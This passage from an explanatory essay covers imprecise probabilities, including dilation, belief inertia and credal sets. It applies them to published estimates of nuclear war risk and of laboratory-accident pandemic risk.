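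The range of 10% to 90% doesn't reflect the evidence the run gives about which economist to trust. The first economist expected a run and the second did not, so an analyst who had trusted them equally would now trust the first nine times as much as the second, which gives a probability of 18%. An analyst using a credal set updates each distribution separately and drops one only if it gave the observed result a probability of zero. Because the set has no weights, she can't shift weight towards the economist who predicted better.

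### Dilation

Dilation occurs when the range for an event widens whichever result of an observation the analyst learns. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) gives conditions under which this happens. Strict dilation requires the new lower end to be below the old one and the new upper end to be above the old one for every possible result. The running example does not meet this definition because the lower end rises if the first step happens.

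The standard example comes from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the way they make the second toss may depend on how the first landed. You know that each toss has a 0.5 probability of heads, but nothing about the link between them, so the probability that both land heads is anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If you learn that the second toss landed heads, you divide that range by 0.5, and your probability that the first landed heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the range 0 to 1. The same happens if the second landed tails. The second toss may have been arranged to match the first or to differ from it, so you can't infer from its result how the first landed.

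In a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Constantinos Goutis argues that dilation adds no new uncertainty. You knew very little about how the two tosses combined before you saw anything. The exact 0.5 for the first toss didn't reflect that ignorance, which affected your estimate only once you saw the result of the second toss.

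### A warning sign

Suppose a stage in a chain has a probability of exactly 0.1 and a warning sign, such as an unusual movement of troops, has a probability of 0.2, but the analyst doesn't know how the two are linked. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability that both happen is between 0 and 0.1. If the sign appears, she divides that range by 0.2, which gives the stage a probability of 0 to 0.5. The probability that the stage happens without the sign is also between 0 and 0.1, so if the sign doesn't appear, she divides by 0.8 and gets 0 to 0.125. In both cases, her estimate widens from exactly 0.1 to a range that extends on both sides of it, which is called dilation.

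Suppose a later step has a probability of 0.5 once the stage has happened, whether or not the sign appears. The probability of the whole chain, which started at exactly 5%, becomes 0–25% if the sign appears and 0–6.25% if it doesn't. The table shows how much better she does if she knows something about the link.

| What the analyst knows about the link | Stage, sign seen | Stage, no sign | Chain, sign seen | Chain, no sign |
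|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–50% | 0–12.5% | 0–25% | 0–6.25% |
| The sign never makes the stage less likely | 10–50% | 0–10% | 5–25% | 0–5% |
| The sign appears in 60–80% of the cases where the stage happens | 30–40% | 2.5–5% | 15–20% | 1.25–2.5% |

Knowing only the direction of the link is enough to prevent strict dilation. Both ranges in the second row include the original 10%, but only as an end point. Pelessoni and Vicig (2021) call this weak dilation in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*. In the third row, the sign is useful evidence. An analyst who is unsure what a sign means may therefore gain more from studying past cases than from watching for the sign.

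### The conditions for dilation

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems relate dilation to correlation. An event is negatively correlated with a result under a distribution if learning the result makes the event less likely, and positively correlated if learning it makes the event more likely. If an observation strictly dilates an event, then for each result, the event is negatively correlated with that result under the distributions that give the event its lowest updated probability, and positively correlated under those that give it its highest.

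A convex credal set must therefore also contain a distribution under which the event and the result are independent. The set includes weighted averages of its members, so the analyst can move gradually from a distribution with a negative correlation to one with a positive correlation, and somewhere on the way the correlation is zero. In the warning-sign example, independence means that the stage and the sign occur together with probability 0.02, and the set contains that distribution as well as others with higher or lower joint probabilities.

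These conditions are necessary for dilation but do not guarantee it. Dilation is guaranteed if, for every result, the event and the result are negatively correlated under some distribution that gives the event its lowest initial probability, and positively correlated under some distribution that gives the event its highest. The warning-sign example meets this condition because every distribution in the set gives the stage the same initial probability of 0.1.

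Dilation, in which the range widens whatever is observed, requires opposing correlations that are large compared with the initial range. Suppose two experts both give a warning sign a probability of 0.5. The first gives a crisis a probability of 0.4, which becomes 0.3 if the sign appears and 0.5 if it doesn't. The second gives it 0.6, which becomes 0.7 with the sign and 0.5 without. Their range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7 if the sign appears, but they agree on 0.5 if it doesn't. Now suppose their initial probabilities are the same but they hold stronger views about the sign, so that the first expert's figures become 0.1 with it and 0.7 without, and the second's become 0.9 and 0.3. The range then widens either way, to 0.1–0.9 with the sign and 0.3–0.7 without.

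Learning about one event can dilate the range for a second, even if learning about the second does not dilate the range for the first. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* proposed a condition meant to be necessary and sufficient for dilation, but Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart found a counterexample. In it, learning whether A happened dilates B's range from 0.25–0.46 to at least 0.2–0.83, but learning that B happened raises the lower end of A's range from 0.25 to 0.27. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019) repaired the condition in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* by comparing the updated probabilities with the ends of the initial range for the event being updated. Correlation is symmetric, so it is not enough by itself to determine which of two events' ranges will dilate.

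Anyone who uses ranges will encounter dilation somewhere. Suppose one step of the running example has a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and an analyst tosses an independent fair coin. Say the coin "matches" the step if it lands heads and the step happens, or lands tails and the step doesn't. Before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly 0.5, whatever the step's probability. Once the coin has landed, on either side, the probability of a match widens to 0.3 to 0.7. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove a general version of this: if an event has a range and the analyst can also use independent coins with precise probabilities, some event will dilate. That event may not be one she cares about, and she is unlikely to care whether a coin matches a step of a catastrophe.

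Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that statisticians who use sets of distributions should not worry about dilation yet, but should not dismiss it either. Dilation had already appeared in an expert system and in a standard method of statistical prediction. The two also find that it is less of a threat when the analyst knows how likely the data are under each hypothesis. If some possible result is more likely under every version of a hypothesis than under any version of its rivals, data of that kind cannot dilate the hypothesis.

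### White's argument and Joyce's reply

The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation discredits imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as ranges. In his puzzle, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know nothing about some proposition X, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and covers the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up.

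Before the toss, your probability of heads was 0.5. If you were sure that X was true, you would conclude from seeing "X" that the coin had landed heads, and if you were sure that X was false, you would conclude tails. The probability of heads after seeing "X" therefore equals the probability of X. If your probability of X is the whole range from 0 to 1, your probability of heads becomes that range too, as it would if "not X" had landed face up. White finds this absurd, because a sentence you know nothing about seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed.

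He also argues from the reflection principle, which holds that your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have later. You know before the toss that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever you see, so by this principle it should already be 0 to 1. But the coin is fair, so your probability for heads before the toss should be 1/2.

The philosopher James Joyce replies that what you see is highly relevant to heads, even though you cannot say in which direction. It would be irrelevant only if X had a probability of exactly 0.5, and nothing justifies that figure when you know nothing about X. He also uses the comparison of a credal set to a committee. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 after seeing "X" and 0.1 after seeing "not X". The two results are equally likely, so this member expects to give heads 0.5 on average. Every other member satisfies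 the reflection principle in the same way. The range is 0 to 1 after either result, but its end points don't show that the members who think heads likely after "X" are the ones who think it unlikely after "not X".

The disagreement is about what probability to give X without evidence. White accepts the principle of indifference, under which X gets a probability of 0.5, and then the probability of the coin's outcome does not dilate. Someone who rejects that principle has little reason to find dilation absurd, although it is still odd that an observation should leave a person less certain whatever it reveals.

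Pedersen and Wheeler try to reconcile the two views. In their version, you toss a fair coin, someone else tosses a coin of unknown bias, and you learn only whether the two match. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and your toss are dependent. But because epistemic irrelevance can hold in only one direction, they think you may keep your probability of 0.5 that your coin landed heads. They support this with a bet in which you guess how your coin landed, and money changes hands only when the coins match. If you always guess heads, an opponent who chooses the other coin's bias can ruin you. If you choose your guess by tossing another fair coin, you break even on average, whatever the bias.

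The bet does not establish the 0.5, because a random guess is right half the time however likely heads is, and so would protect someone with a range of 0 to 1 just as well. If the two tosses are independent, the probability that your coin landed heads, given that the tosses match, equals the bias of the other coin. Keeping 0.5 therefore means leaving out distributions that seem consistent with the story. Pedersen and Wheeler are more concerned to show that a credal set can represent this than to defend it as the correct model.

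But they call dilation reasonable in Walley's example, where the second toss may really depend on the first. The warning sign with an unknown link is the same kind of case, so their argument is unlikely to remove the 0 to 0.5 range.

### Good's theorem and dynamic consistency

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone with a single probability distribution. Without the evidence, she would choose a certain act. That act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are. After seeing a result, she can still choose the same act, and she will switch only if another act now has higher expected utility. On average, she therefore does at least as well as she would without the evidence. The proof assumes that she will update by conditioning on the result, and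 that getting the evidence uses no resources and does not change what happens.

This theorem fails under dilation for someone who follows maxmin expected utility. Suppose that the catastrophe at the end of the warning-sign chain would cost 100 units, and a safeguard costing 6 would prevent it for certain. Before looking for the sign, the analyst puts the probability of catastrophe at exactly 5%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 5, and she doesn't buy the safeguard. If she sees the sign, the worst-case expected cost of doing nothing rises to 25, and she buys it. If she sees no sign, the worst case is 6.25, and she still buys it. Looking therefore leads her to pay 6 whatever she learns, when she currently expects doing nothing to cost only 5. She should be willing to pay up to 1 unit to avoid seeing free evidence.

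Her choices are dynamically inconsistent, because she prefers one act now but will prefer another whatever the result. She could avoid this by using her original credal set to choose a complete plan before she looks, and then sticking to it. The table gives the worst-case expected cost of each plan.

| Plan | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never buy | 5 |
| Always buy | 6 |
| Buy only if the sign appears | 6.2 |
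| Buy only if it does not appear | 9.8 |

Free evidence cannot hurt a person who plans this way, because she can always plan to ignore it. But she then has to do nothing after the sign appears, even though her range for the probability of catastrophe reaches 25%, and an official would struggle to explain that decision afterwards.

There are other ways to avoid dilation, but each has a drawback. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who found dilation in an expert system, suggested not collecting the information that causes it. Henry Kyburg's theory avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but this conflicts with ordinary Bayesian updating. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine changing the updating rule and allowing only credal sets that cannot dilate.

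Knowing more about the sign removes the conflict in this example. If the sign appears in 60–80% of the cases where the stage happens, the analyst buys the safeguard only when she sees the sign. Her expected cost then falls from 5 units to between 2.2 and 3.2, so the sign is worth at least 1.8 units to her.

### Credal sets that cannot dilate

A credal set is rectangular with respect to an observation if it allows every combination of probabilities for the result and distributions after each result. If the set is rectangular in this sense, the observation cannot strictly dilate any event.

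Let W be the warning sign, w its probability, and A any event. Every distribution satisfies

P(A) = w × P(A given W) + (1 − w) × P(A given not W).

Because the set allows every combination, the two conditional probabilities can both be at their lowest together. For a fixed w, the lower probability of A is therefore

w × (lowest P(A given W)) + (1 − w) × (lowest P(A given not W)).

This is a weighted average of the two conditional lower probabilities. Strict dilation requires both of them to be below it, which is impossible for a weighted average. If w has a range, the analyst uses the value of w that makes the average smallest, and the result is still a weighted average. The same argument applies to the upper end.

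Making the warning-sign set rectangular without changing the ranges after each result widens the initial range. The analyst must allow a probability of 0.5 after the sign to go with 0.125 after its absence, so the initial upper probability of the stage is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.2, and the lower probability is 0. A stage she knew to have a probability of exactly 0.1 now has a range of 0 to 0.2, and the chain goes from 5% to a range of 0–10%. She would buy the safeguard at once, and would have paid up to 10 units for it. Her choices are consistent, but only because she acts from the start on probabilities she had ruled out. In Walley's example, she would have to give a fair coin a range of 0 to 1 before she learned anything.

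A rectangular set also rules out the opposite of dilation, which Pelessoni and Vicig call constriction. In strict constriction, the range after every result lies inside the original range and touches neither end. With a rectangular set, the low end of the original range is a weighted average of the low ends after each result, so it cannot be below all of them. Pelessoni and Vicig find constriction very hard to obtain in their own models, so ruling it out may matter little.

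The running example is rectangular if the analyst learns about the steps in order. The upper end before the first step, 11.8%, is 0.7 times the upper end if that step happens, 16.8%, plus 0.3 times zero if it doesn't. But the order matters. Suppose the second step could happen without the first and has a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 either way. If she learns about the second step first, the range for the first dilates from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.16–0.84, whether or not the second happened. If it did happen, the low end comes from combining a 0.3 chance of the first step with a 0.3 chance of the second if the first happened and 0.7 if it didn't.

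Under strong independence, the second step would have the same probability in both cases, and learning about it would leave the first step at 0.3–0.7. The total for all six steps does not dilate under either assumption, since it falls to zero if the second step fails. But an analyst who learns about a late stage before the early ones needs to consider how likely that stage was without them, which the chain does not include.

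### Ranges that never narrow

Evidence can also fail to narrow a credal set. Suppose an analyst finds evidence that is ten times as likely if a step will happen as if it won't. She updates each probability in her range by multiplying its odds by ten. The table shows the results for three starting ranges, after one such piece of evidence and after three independent ones.

| Range before | After one piece of evidence | After three |
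|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.7 | 0.81–0.96 | 0.998–0.9996 |
| 0.01–0.99 | 0.09–0.999 | 0.91–0.99999 |
| 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

A range from 0 to 1 never moves, because a probability of 0 stays at 0 and a probability of 1 stays at 1, whatever the evidence. Excluding the two end points does not help, since values close enough to 0 or 1 will still be near them after the update. Philosophers call this belief inertia. If the range for one step has a lower end of zero, no evidence short of proof that the step has happened can raise the lower end of the range for the whole chain.

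Inertia can affect narrower ranges when the evidence comes from repeated cases. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias. Someone who admits every possible opinion about the bias has a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of heads on the next toss. Her range is still 0 to 1 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, because for any probability between 0 and 1, some opinion she admits yields that probability after those tosses.

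Vallinder then proves that limiting the starting range does not ensure that data will narrow it. For example, an analyst estimating one step in a chain might admit every opinion whose starting estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7 and that rules out no interval of frequencies in advance. One such opinion puts the escalation rate for crises at 30%, with the confidence that a million past crises would justify. If 500 of the next 1,000 crises escalate, its estimate rises only from 0.3 to 0.3002. No amount of data will make the range narrower than 0.3 to 0.7.

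Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of successes to failures assumed in each starting opinion. That ratio determines only the starting estimate, so the set still includes very confident opinions, which keep the range from narrowing. Limiting the weight of each starting opinion solves this problem. If each counts for at most ten past crises, a range of 0.3 to 0.7 narrows to about 0.44–0.56 after 12 of 24 crises escalate, and to about 0.498–0.502 after 500 of 1,000.

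But the limit of ten is a judgement, and Vallinder argues that relying on judgement is a serious problem for people who adopt credal sets to avoid claiming more than their evidence supports. He says that, with no evidence, they can require only that opinions match any objective chances and respect any symmetries they learn of, and perhaps avoid 0 and 1. These rules don't limit the initial probability of any uncertain claim, so almost every belief must start with a range of 0 to 1, and nearly all their beliefs will be inert. He concludes that they must allow some judgement in choosing the starting set, which removes much of their advantage over people who choose a single number.

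Joyce accepts inertia for the coin, arguing that someone who knows nothing about it also knows nothing about how tosses should change her mind. This view is consistent, but it would make ranges useless for much ordinary learning. Walley regards 0 to 1 as a trivial model of complete ignorance, and notes that a slightly narrower range can give reasonable results after evidence, as the second row of the table shows. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also maintains that inertia does not affect a large class of credal sets. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving both inertia and violations of reflection with rules that apply to the set as a whole instead of to each distribution in it.

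Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia creates another problem, because a person's beliefs may depend on whether she thought of a possibility before or after getting the evidence. This could matter for catastrophe estimates, because analysts often think of a new route to catastrophe only after studying the evidence about the old ones.

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by giving a step a range of 0 to 1 only if she is willing to learn nothing about that step from later evidence. If she expects to revise a step as cases accumulate, she should also say how many past cases her starting range counts as.

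## Worked case: nuclear war

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war combine steps that analysts can count, such as false alarms, with steps that have never happened, such as a leader launching missiles in response to one. One published estimate combines the steps by multiplying the low ends of their ranges together and the high ends together, while another uses a simulation.

### Hellman's chain

Hellman published his chain in 2008 in "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence" and restated it in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students at Stanford University. The chain covers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He found three events in the 50 years from 1960 that could have started such a crisis: American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in Eastern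 Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis.

| Step | Basis | Lower end | Upper end | Ratio width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis, per year | 3 events in 50 years | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 of 3 events | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Participants' statements | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Full-scale war follows | Judgement | 10% | 50% | 5 |
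| All four, per year | | 0.02% | 0.5% | 25 |

Multiplying the low ends of the steps together, and then the high ends, gives exactly the range Hellman published. The ratio between the top and bottom of that range comes entirely from the nuclear use and full-scale war steps, because he gave the other two steps single values.

Those two single values are less certain than they look. Hellman counts three events in 50 years, one of which led to a crisis, so his estimate is 3/50 × 1/3, or one crisis in 50 years. Ten events with one crisis would give the same result, 10/50 × 1/10. The estimate therefore depends on the single crisis, and his debatable list of events has no effect on it. He accepts that someone could argue for 1% or 4% a year instead of 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for a rate, given one occurrence in 50 years, is much wider, from 0.05% to 11%.

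The range for nuclear use is also a choice. Its upper part reflects President Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of war in 1962 at about 1%. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. That is a good reason to raise Bundy's estimate, but Soviet records also show that Moscow, after some hesitation, told its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons. Hellman replies that the commander almost certainly could have used them without permission.

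Hellman also notes in his handout that Kennedy may have meant full-scale war. If so, the range for nuclear use already includes escalation, and the last step counts it twice. Hellman kept that step to avoid seeming alarmist. The table shows how each of these choices changes the result.

| Version of the chain | Lower end, per year | Upper end, per year | Ratio width |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.02% | 0.5% | 25 |
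| Crisis rate of 1–4% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Nuclear use at 1–50%, to include Bundy | 0.002% | 0.5% | 250 |
| Crisis rate of 0.05–11% | 0.0005% | 2.8% | 5,500 |
| No separate step for full-scale war | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |

Using the confidence interval, the crisis rate, which combines the two data-based steps, has a ratio width of 220, compared with 5 for each judgement-based step. The ends of this mixed range are hard to interpret, but the comparison shows that an estimate based on counts can be more uncertain than one based on opinion.

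Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. This holds for the chain as a whole, but 0.02% is a lower bound only if one accepts the 10% figures.

### A model of false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. When satellites or radar indicate a missile launch, American operators investigate. If the other type of sensor confirms it, officers assess the threat, and if they are confident enough, they brief the president, who has to decide before the incoming missiles could disrupt a response. The paper assumes that the Russian system works in much the same way.

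Their model is a fault tree that multiplies the values along each route to a launch and adds the results. The last two columns of the table follow from the distributions in the paper.

| Input | Basis | Middle 90% | Ratio width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | Hellman's count | 0.8–4.9% | 6 |
| Length of a crisis | Events of 1962 | 14–29 days | 2 |
| Confirmed alarm reaches the leaders | None known in the US | 0.07–3.9% | 57 |
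| Leaders launch, calm | One case, in 1995 | 2.5–78% | 31 |
| Leaders launch, crisis | No cases | 5–95% | 19 |

In the 1995 case, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability as equally likely and then update on that record, which gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). The table's figures for a confirmed alarm reaching the leaders assume two confirmed alarms a year for 37 years.

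Multiplying all the lowest input values together, and then all the highest, gives a range too wide to be useful here. The lower end is zero because several inputs can be zero. At the upper end, two confirmed alarms a year that always reached the leaders and always provoked a launch would make a launch within the year about 86% likely. Barrett and colleagues instead drew 10,000 sets of input values and got a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with the middle 90% of results running from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would launch only during a crisis, the mean was 1% and the median 0.3%, with the middle 90% running from 0.001% to 5%. Under that assumption, no result could exceed 6%, their highest figure for the chance of a crisis.

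The simulated range is much narrower than 0 to 86% because of the shapes of the distributions and the assumption that most inputs are uncorrelated. The model uses a uniform distribution, chosen without any data, for a leader's decision in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues warn that such choices probably make some inputs too high, while routes to war missing from the model make the total too low. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure.

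In a crisis, the step with the widest uncertainty range is whether operators can dismiss an alarm in time. In the paper, the most likely time to resolve an alarm is 3.5 minutes. If Russian leaders have 16 minutes, as they might for a land-based missile, about 1% of alarms are still unresolved when time runs out. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave them almost no time, so nearly all alarms would be unresolved. Decision times are also among the most important inputs in the paper's sensitivity analysis, along with the number of confirmed alarms and the chance that leaders launch.

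The rate of confirmed alarms and the estimated chance that each one reaches the leaders offset each other, because fewer alarms mean fewer chances for an error but also less evidence that officers catch errors. Suppose there have been two confirmed alarms a year for 37 years and none has reached the leaders. The mean estimate of the chance that the next one will is 1/76, so the expected number reaching them is 2/76, or about 0.026, a year. With one alarm a year, the expected number is 1/39, which is also about 0.026.

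### Crisis as a shared cause

A political crisis can make false alarms more dangerous and leaders more willing to launch. A multi-step estimate accounts for this only if the probabilities of its later steps are conditional on the crisis. Hellman's estimate meets this condition because he bases his range for nuclear use on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

The crisis rate and the later steps must refer to the same kind of crisis. Counting milder confrontations could raise the rate to 4%, but Kennedy's odds would not apply to those. Barrett and colleagues' upper limit of 6% a year has this problem, because it treats all three of Hellman's possible starting events as crises and the model gives leaders the same chance of launching in each.

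Their model does treat crisis and calm differently in other ways. It requires both types of sensor to indicate an attack in calm periods but only one in a crisis, when an alarm that operators have not resolved in time also counts. Barrett and colleagues explain in their appendix that American officers feared a sensor failure during a crisis might be sabotage. The model also sets the average chance that leaders launch at 50% in a crisis and 33% in calm periods.

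The other inputs depend less on the crisis. The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, a period with no crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The paper gives one formula for the chance that a confirmed alarm reaches the leaders, and nearly all the alarms it is based on occurred in calm periods.

A simplified, one-country version of the model shows the effect of separating crisis from calm. It assumes that two confirmed alarms occur each year, the highest number in the American records, and that a third of single-sensor alarms are still unresolved when time runs out in a crisis. The other inputs are averages of the paper's values.

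| Input | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year | 99.84% | 0.16% |
| Serious alarms, as a yearly rate | 2 | 50 |
| Chance that one reaches the leaders | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Chance that they launch | 33% | 50% |
| Contribution to the yearly risk | 0.88% | 0.05% |

The total is 0.93% a year. Ignoring the distinction and averaging each input over the whole year gives 2.08 alarms × 1.3% × 33.4%, or 0.91%. The difference is trivial because calm periods account for most of the risk in this version.

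Now suppose that leaders would never launch in calm periods. Estimating the risk separately for crisis and calm gives 0.05% a year, but averaging across the two gives 0.002%, which is 24 times too low. The average chance of a launch is tiny because leaders are ready to launch only 0.16% of the time, and the average alarm rate doesn't reflect how much more frequent serious alarms are during that time.

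The chance that an alarm reaches the leaders is the step that most needs a separate estimate for crises. In the full model, crises account for about half the risk. To match that, the simplified version would need about one serious alarm in four to reach the leaders during a crisis, instead of one in 76. Officers who expect an attack might well pass on that many, but peacetime records can't show whether they would.

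If half the risk comes from crises, that half falls within an average of about 14 hours a year. Hellman similarly suggests that the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk of the whole nuclear deterrence era, which he dates from 1955.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries secretly lowered their alert levels half the time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%. But both would probably return to full alert in every crisis. In that case, only the half of the risk that arises in calm periods would shrink, and the reduction in total risk would be closer to a quarter.

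An average rate can also be misleading during a crisis. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares nuclear risk to Russian roulette. He writes that the world pulled the trigger about once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine, and has pulled it once a year during the war. With a six-chambered gun, that raises the risk from about 1% a year to 17%, far above the top of his 2008 range. His 2008 figures apply only when nobody knows whether a crisis is coming.

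### What the historical record can limit

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which limits how high the total estimate can be, but only loosely. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war would statistically justify rejecting any model with a mean above 8% a year. Their own mean of 2% would give a 47% chance of 37 years without one, so the record is consistent with their estimate.

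The record is even less useful for choosing between the ends of Hellman's range. Over the 66 years from 1955, the chance of no war would be 99% at a risk of 0.02% a year and 72% at 0.5% a year. Peace is therefore only 1.4 times as likely at the lower end as at the upper end.

The historical record is useful mainly for estimating the probabilities of the early steps. It includes many false alarms and at least one major crisis, but only one known case in which leaders considered launching in response to an alarm. It includes no cases between nuclear-armed opponents that could be used to estimate the probability of first use escalating to full-scale war.

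Hellman tries to get more from the record by studying near misses. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that landed tails, and argues that a coin that teetered on its edge before falling is evidence of danger. He also suggests using war games for the steps nobody has reached. In 2018 the head of US Strategic Command described a game that ended in global nuclear war. War games can show how escalation might happen, but players who know no one will die may take greater risks than real leaders.

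A near miss shows both that a dangerous sequence began and that something stopped it. A long list of false alarms therefore raises the estimated probability of the early steps and lowers that of the later ones. The net effect on the overall estimate depends on whether officers followed a reliable procedure or were lucky, and the number of false alarms isn't enough to tell which.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that the list of known close calls is biased and incomplete because of classified records, so at best it can help set a lower bound. The American command responsible for missile warning also has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

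How a model uses a case can matter as much as the number of cases. Barrett and colleagues count the 1995 rocket as one occasion on which leaders held back, but their formula for alarms reaching the leaders seems to assume that none ever has. Counting the 1995 alarm in that formula too would roughly double the average, from 1/76 to 2/76.

### Forecasts of the whole event

The Forecasting Research Institute (2024), working with the Open Nuclear Network, asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* reports a median of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

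| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's chain | Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Launch after a false alarm | 0.02–7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, crisis only | Launch after a false alarm | 0.001–5% |
| Experts, median | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, median | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Both medians fall inside all three chained ranges, but this only weakly supports the chained estimates, because the ranges are wide and the events differ. The panel's question covers every route to 10 million deaths, including a war between India and Pakistan, while each chain covers one route to war between the United States and Russia. One route cannot be more likely than all routes together, so if a full-scale war would kill at least 10 million people, anyone who accepts the experts' estimate of 0.24%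 should reject the part of Hellman's range above it.

The conflict with the false alarm model is sharper. Its median is nearly four times the experts' and about nineteen times the superforecasters'. The gap would be smaller if many of the launches in the model killed fewer than 10 million people. Otherwise, either the model's estimate of the risk from false alarms is too high or most of the panel's estimates are too low. Barrett and colleagues suspect that some of their inputs are too high, including the crisis rate, which is based mostly on the Cold War.

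The panel's median doesn't show how widely its members disagreed, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2045. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved much sooner. Survey design can also shift the answers. Barrett and colleagues used a 2005 survey of security experts for nuclear terrorism. They think it probably overstated what its respondents believed, because the answer options drew people towards certain numbers.

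A multi-step estimate lets critics identify the step they dispute, which a whole-event forecast does not. It can also show the effect of changing one step. In the false alarm model, for example, moving both countries' missile submarines away from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3%. But precise estimates for each step can hide a lack of evidence. Hellman admits that the method suits pumps, which either work or fail, better than crises, which vary in severity and depend on human decisions.

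Many researchers regard these methods as complements. An article based on the panel, listed by Harvard's Belfer Center, presents forecasting as an addition to formal models, scenarios, war games and surveys, each of which has limits. Scouras takes a similar view in *Reflections* of historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems. But the methods are not independent checks on one another. Hellman's range for nuclear use comes from what Kennedy and his advisers thought, so his chain also relies on expert judgement at its most important step.

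Forecasters can help more directly by estimating the steps that have no historical record. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, compared skilled forecasters with subject specialists on the probability of nuclear use and of escalation after it, Hellman's last two steps. If such work justified narrowing the range for full-scale war from 10–50% to 10–20%, his overall range would shrink to 0.02–0.2% a year.

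## Worked case: engineered pandemics

Published estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens vary even more than those for nuclear war. In one dispute, both sides multiplied estimates for the same kind of chain of steps, and their results differed by a factor of about 40 million.

### Two estimates of a laboratory accident

In 2012 two research groups, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC, published experiments in which modified H5N1 bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with a rough calculation of the harm an accident might cause. Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza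 Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) by adjusting their figures for the safeguards in his own laboratory.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded infection rate | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years (0.2%) | Below 1 in 70,000 person-years |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | × 0.1 |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | × 0.35 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | × 0.2 |
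| Infection spreads | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | No adjustment | × 0.01 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | × 0.01 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | × 0.5 |
| Infection that spreads, per year | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² per person |
| Share of the world infected | 24–38% | Lower, no figure |
| Share of the infected who die | 1–60% | Lower, no figure |
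| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | No figure |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll seems to contain an error. With 7 billion people, their inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They also report an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, and the 2,000 matches a low end of 20 million deaths, so they probably dropped a zero when they wrote 2 million.

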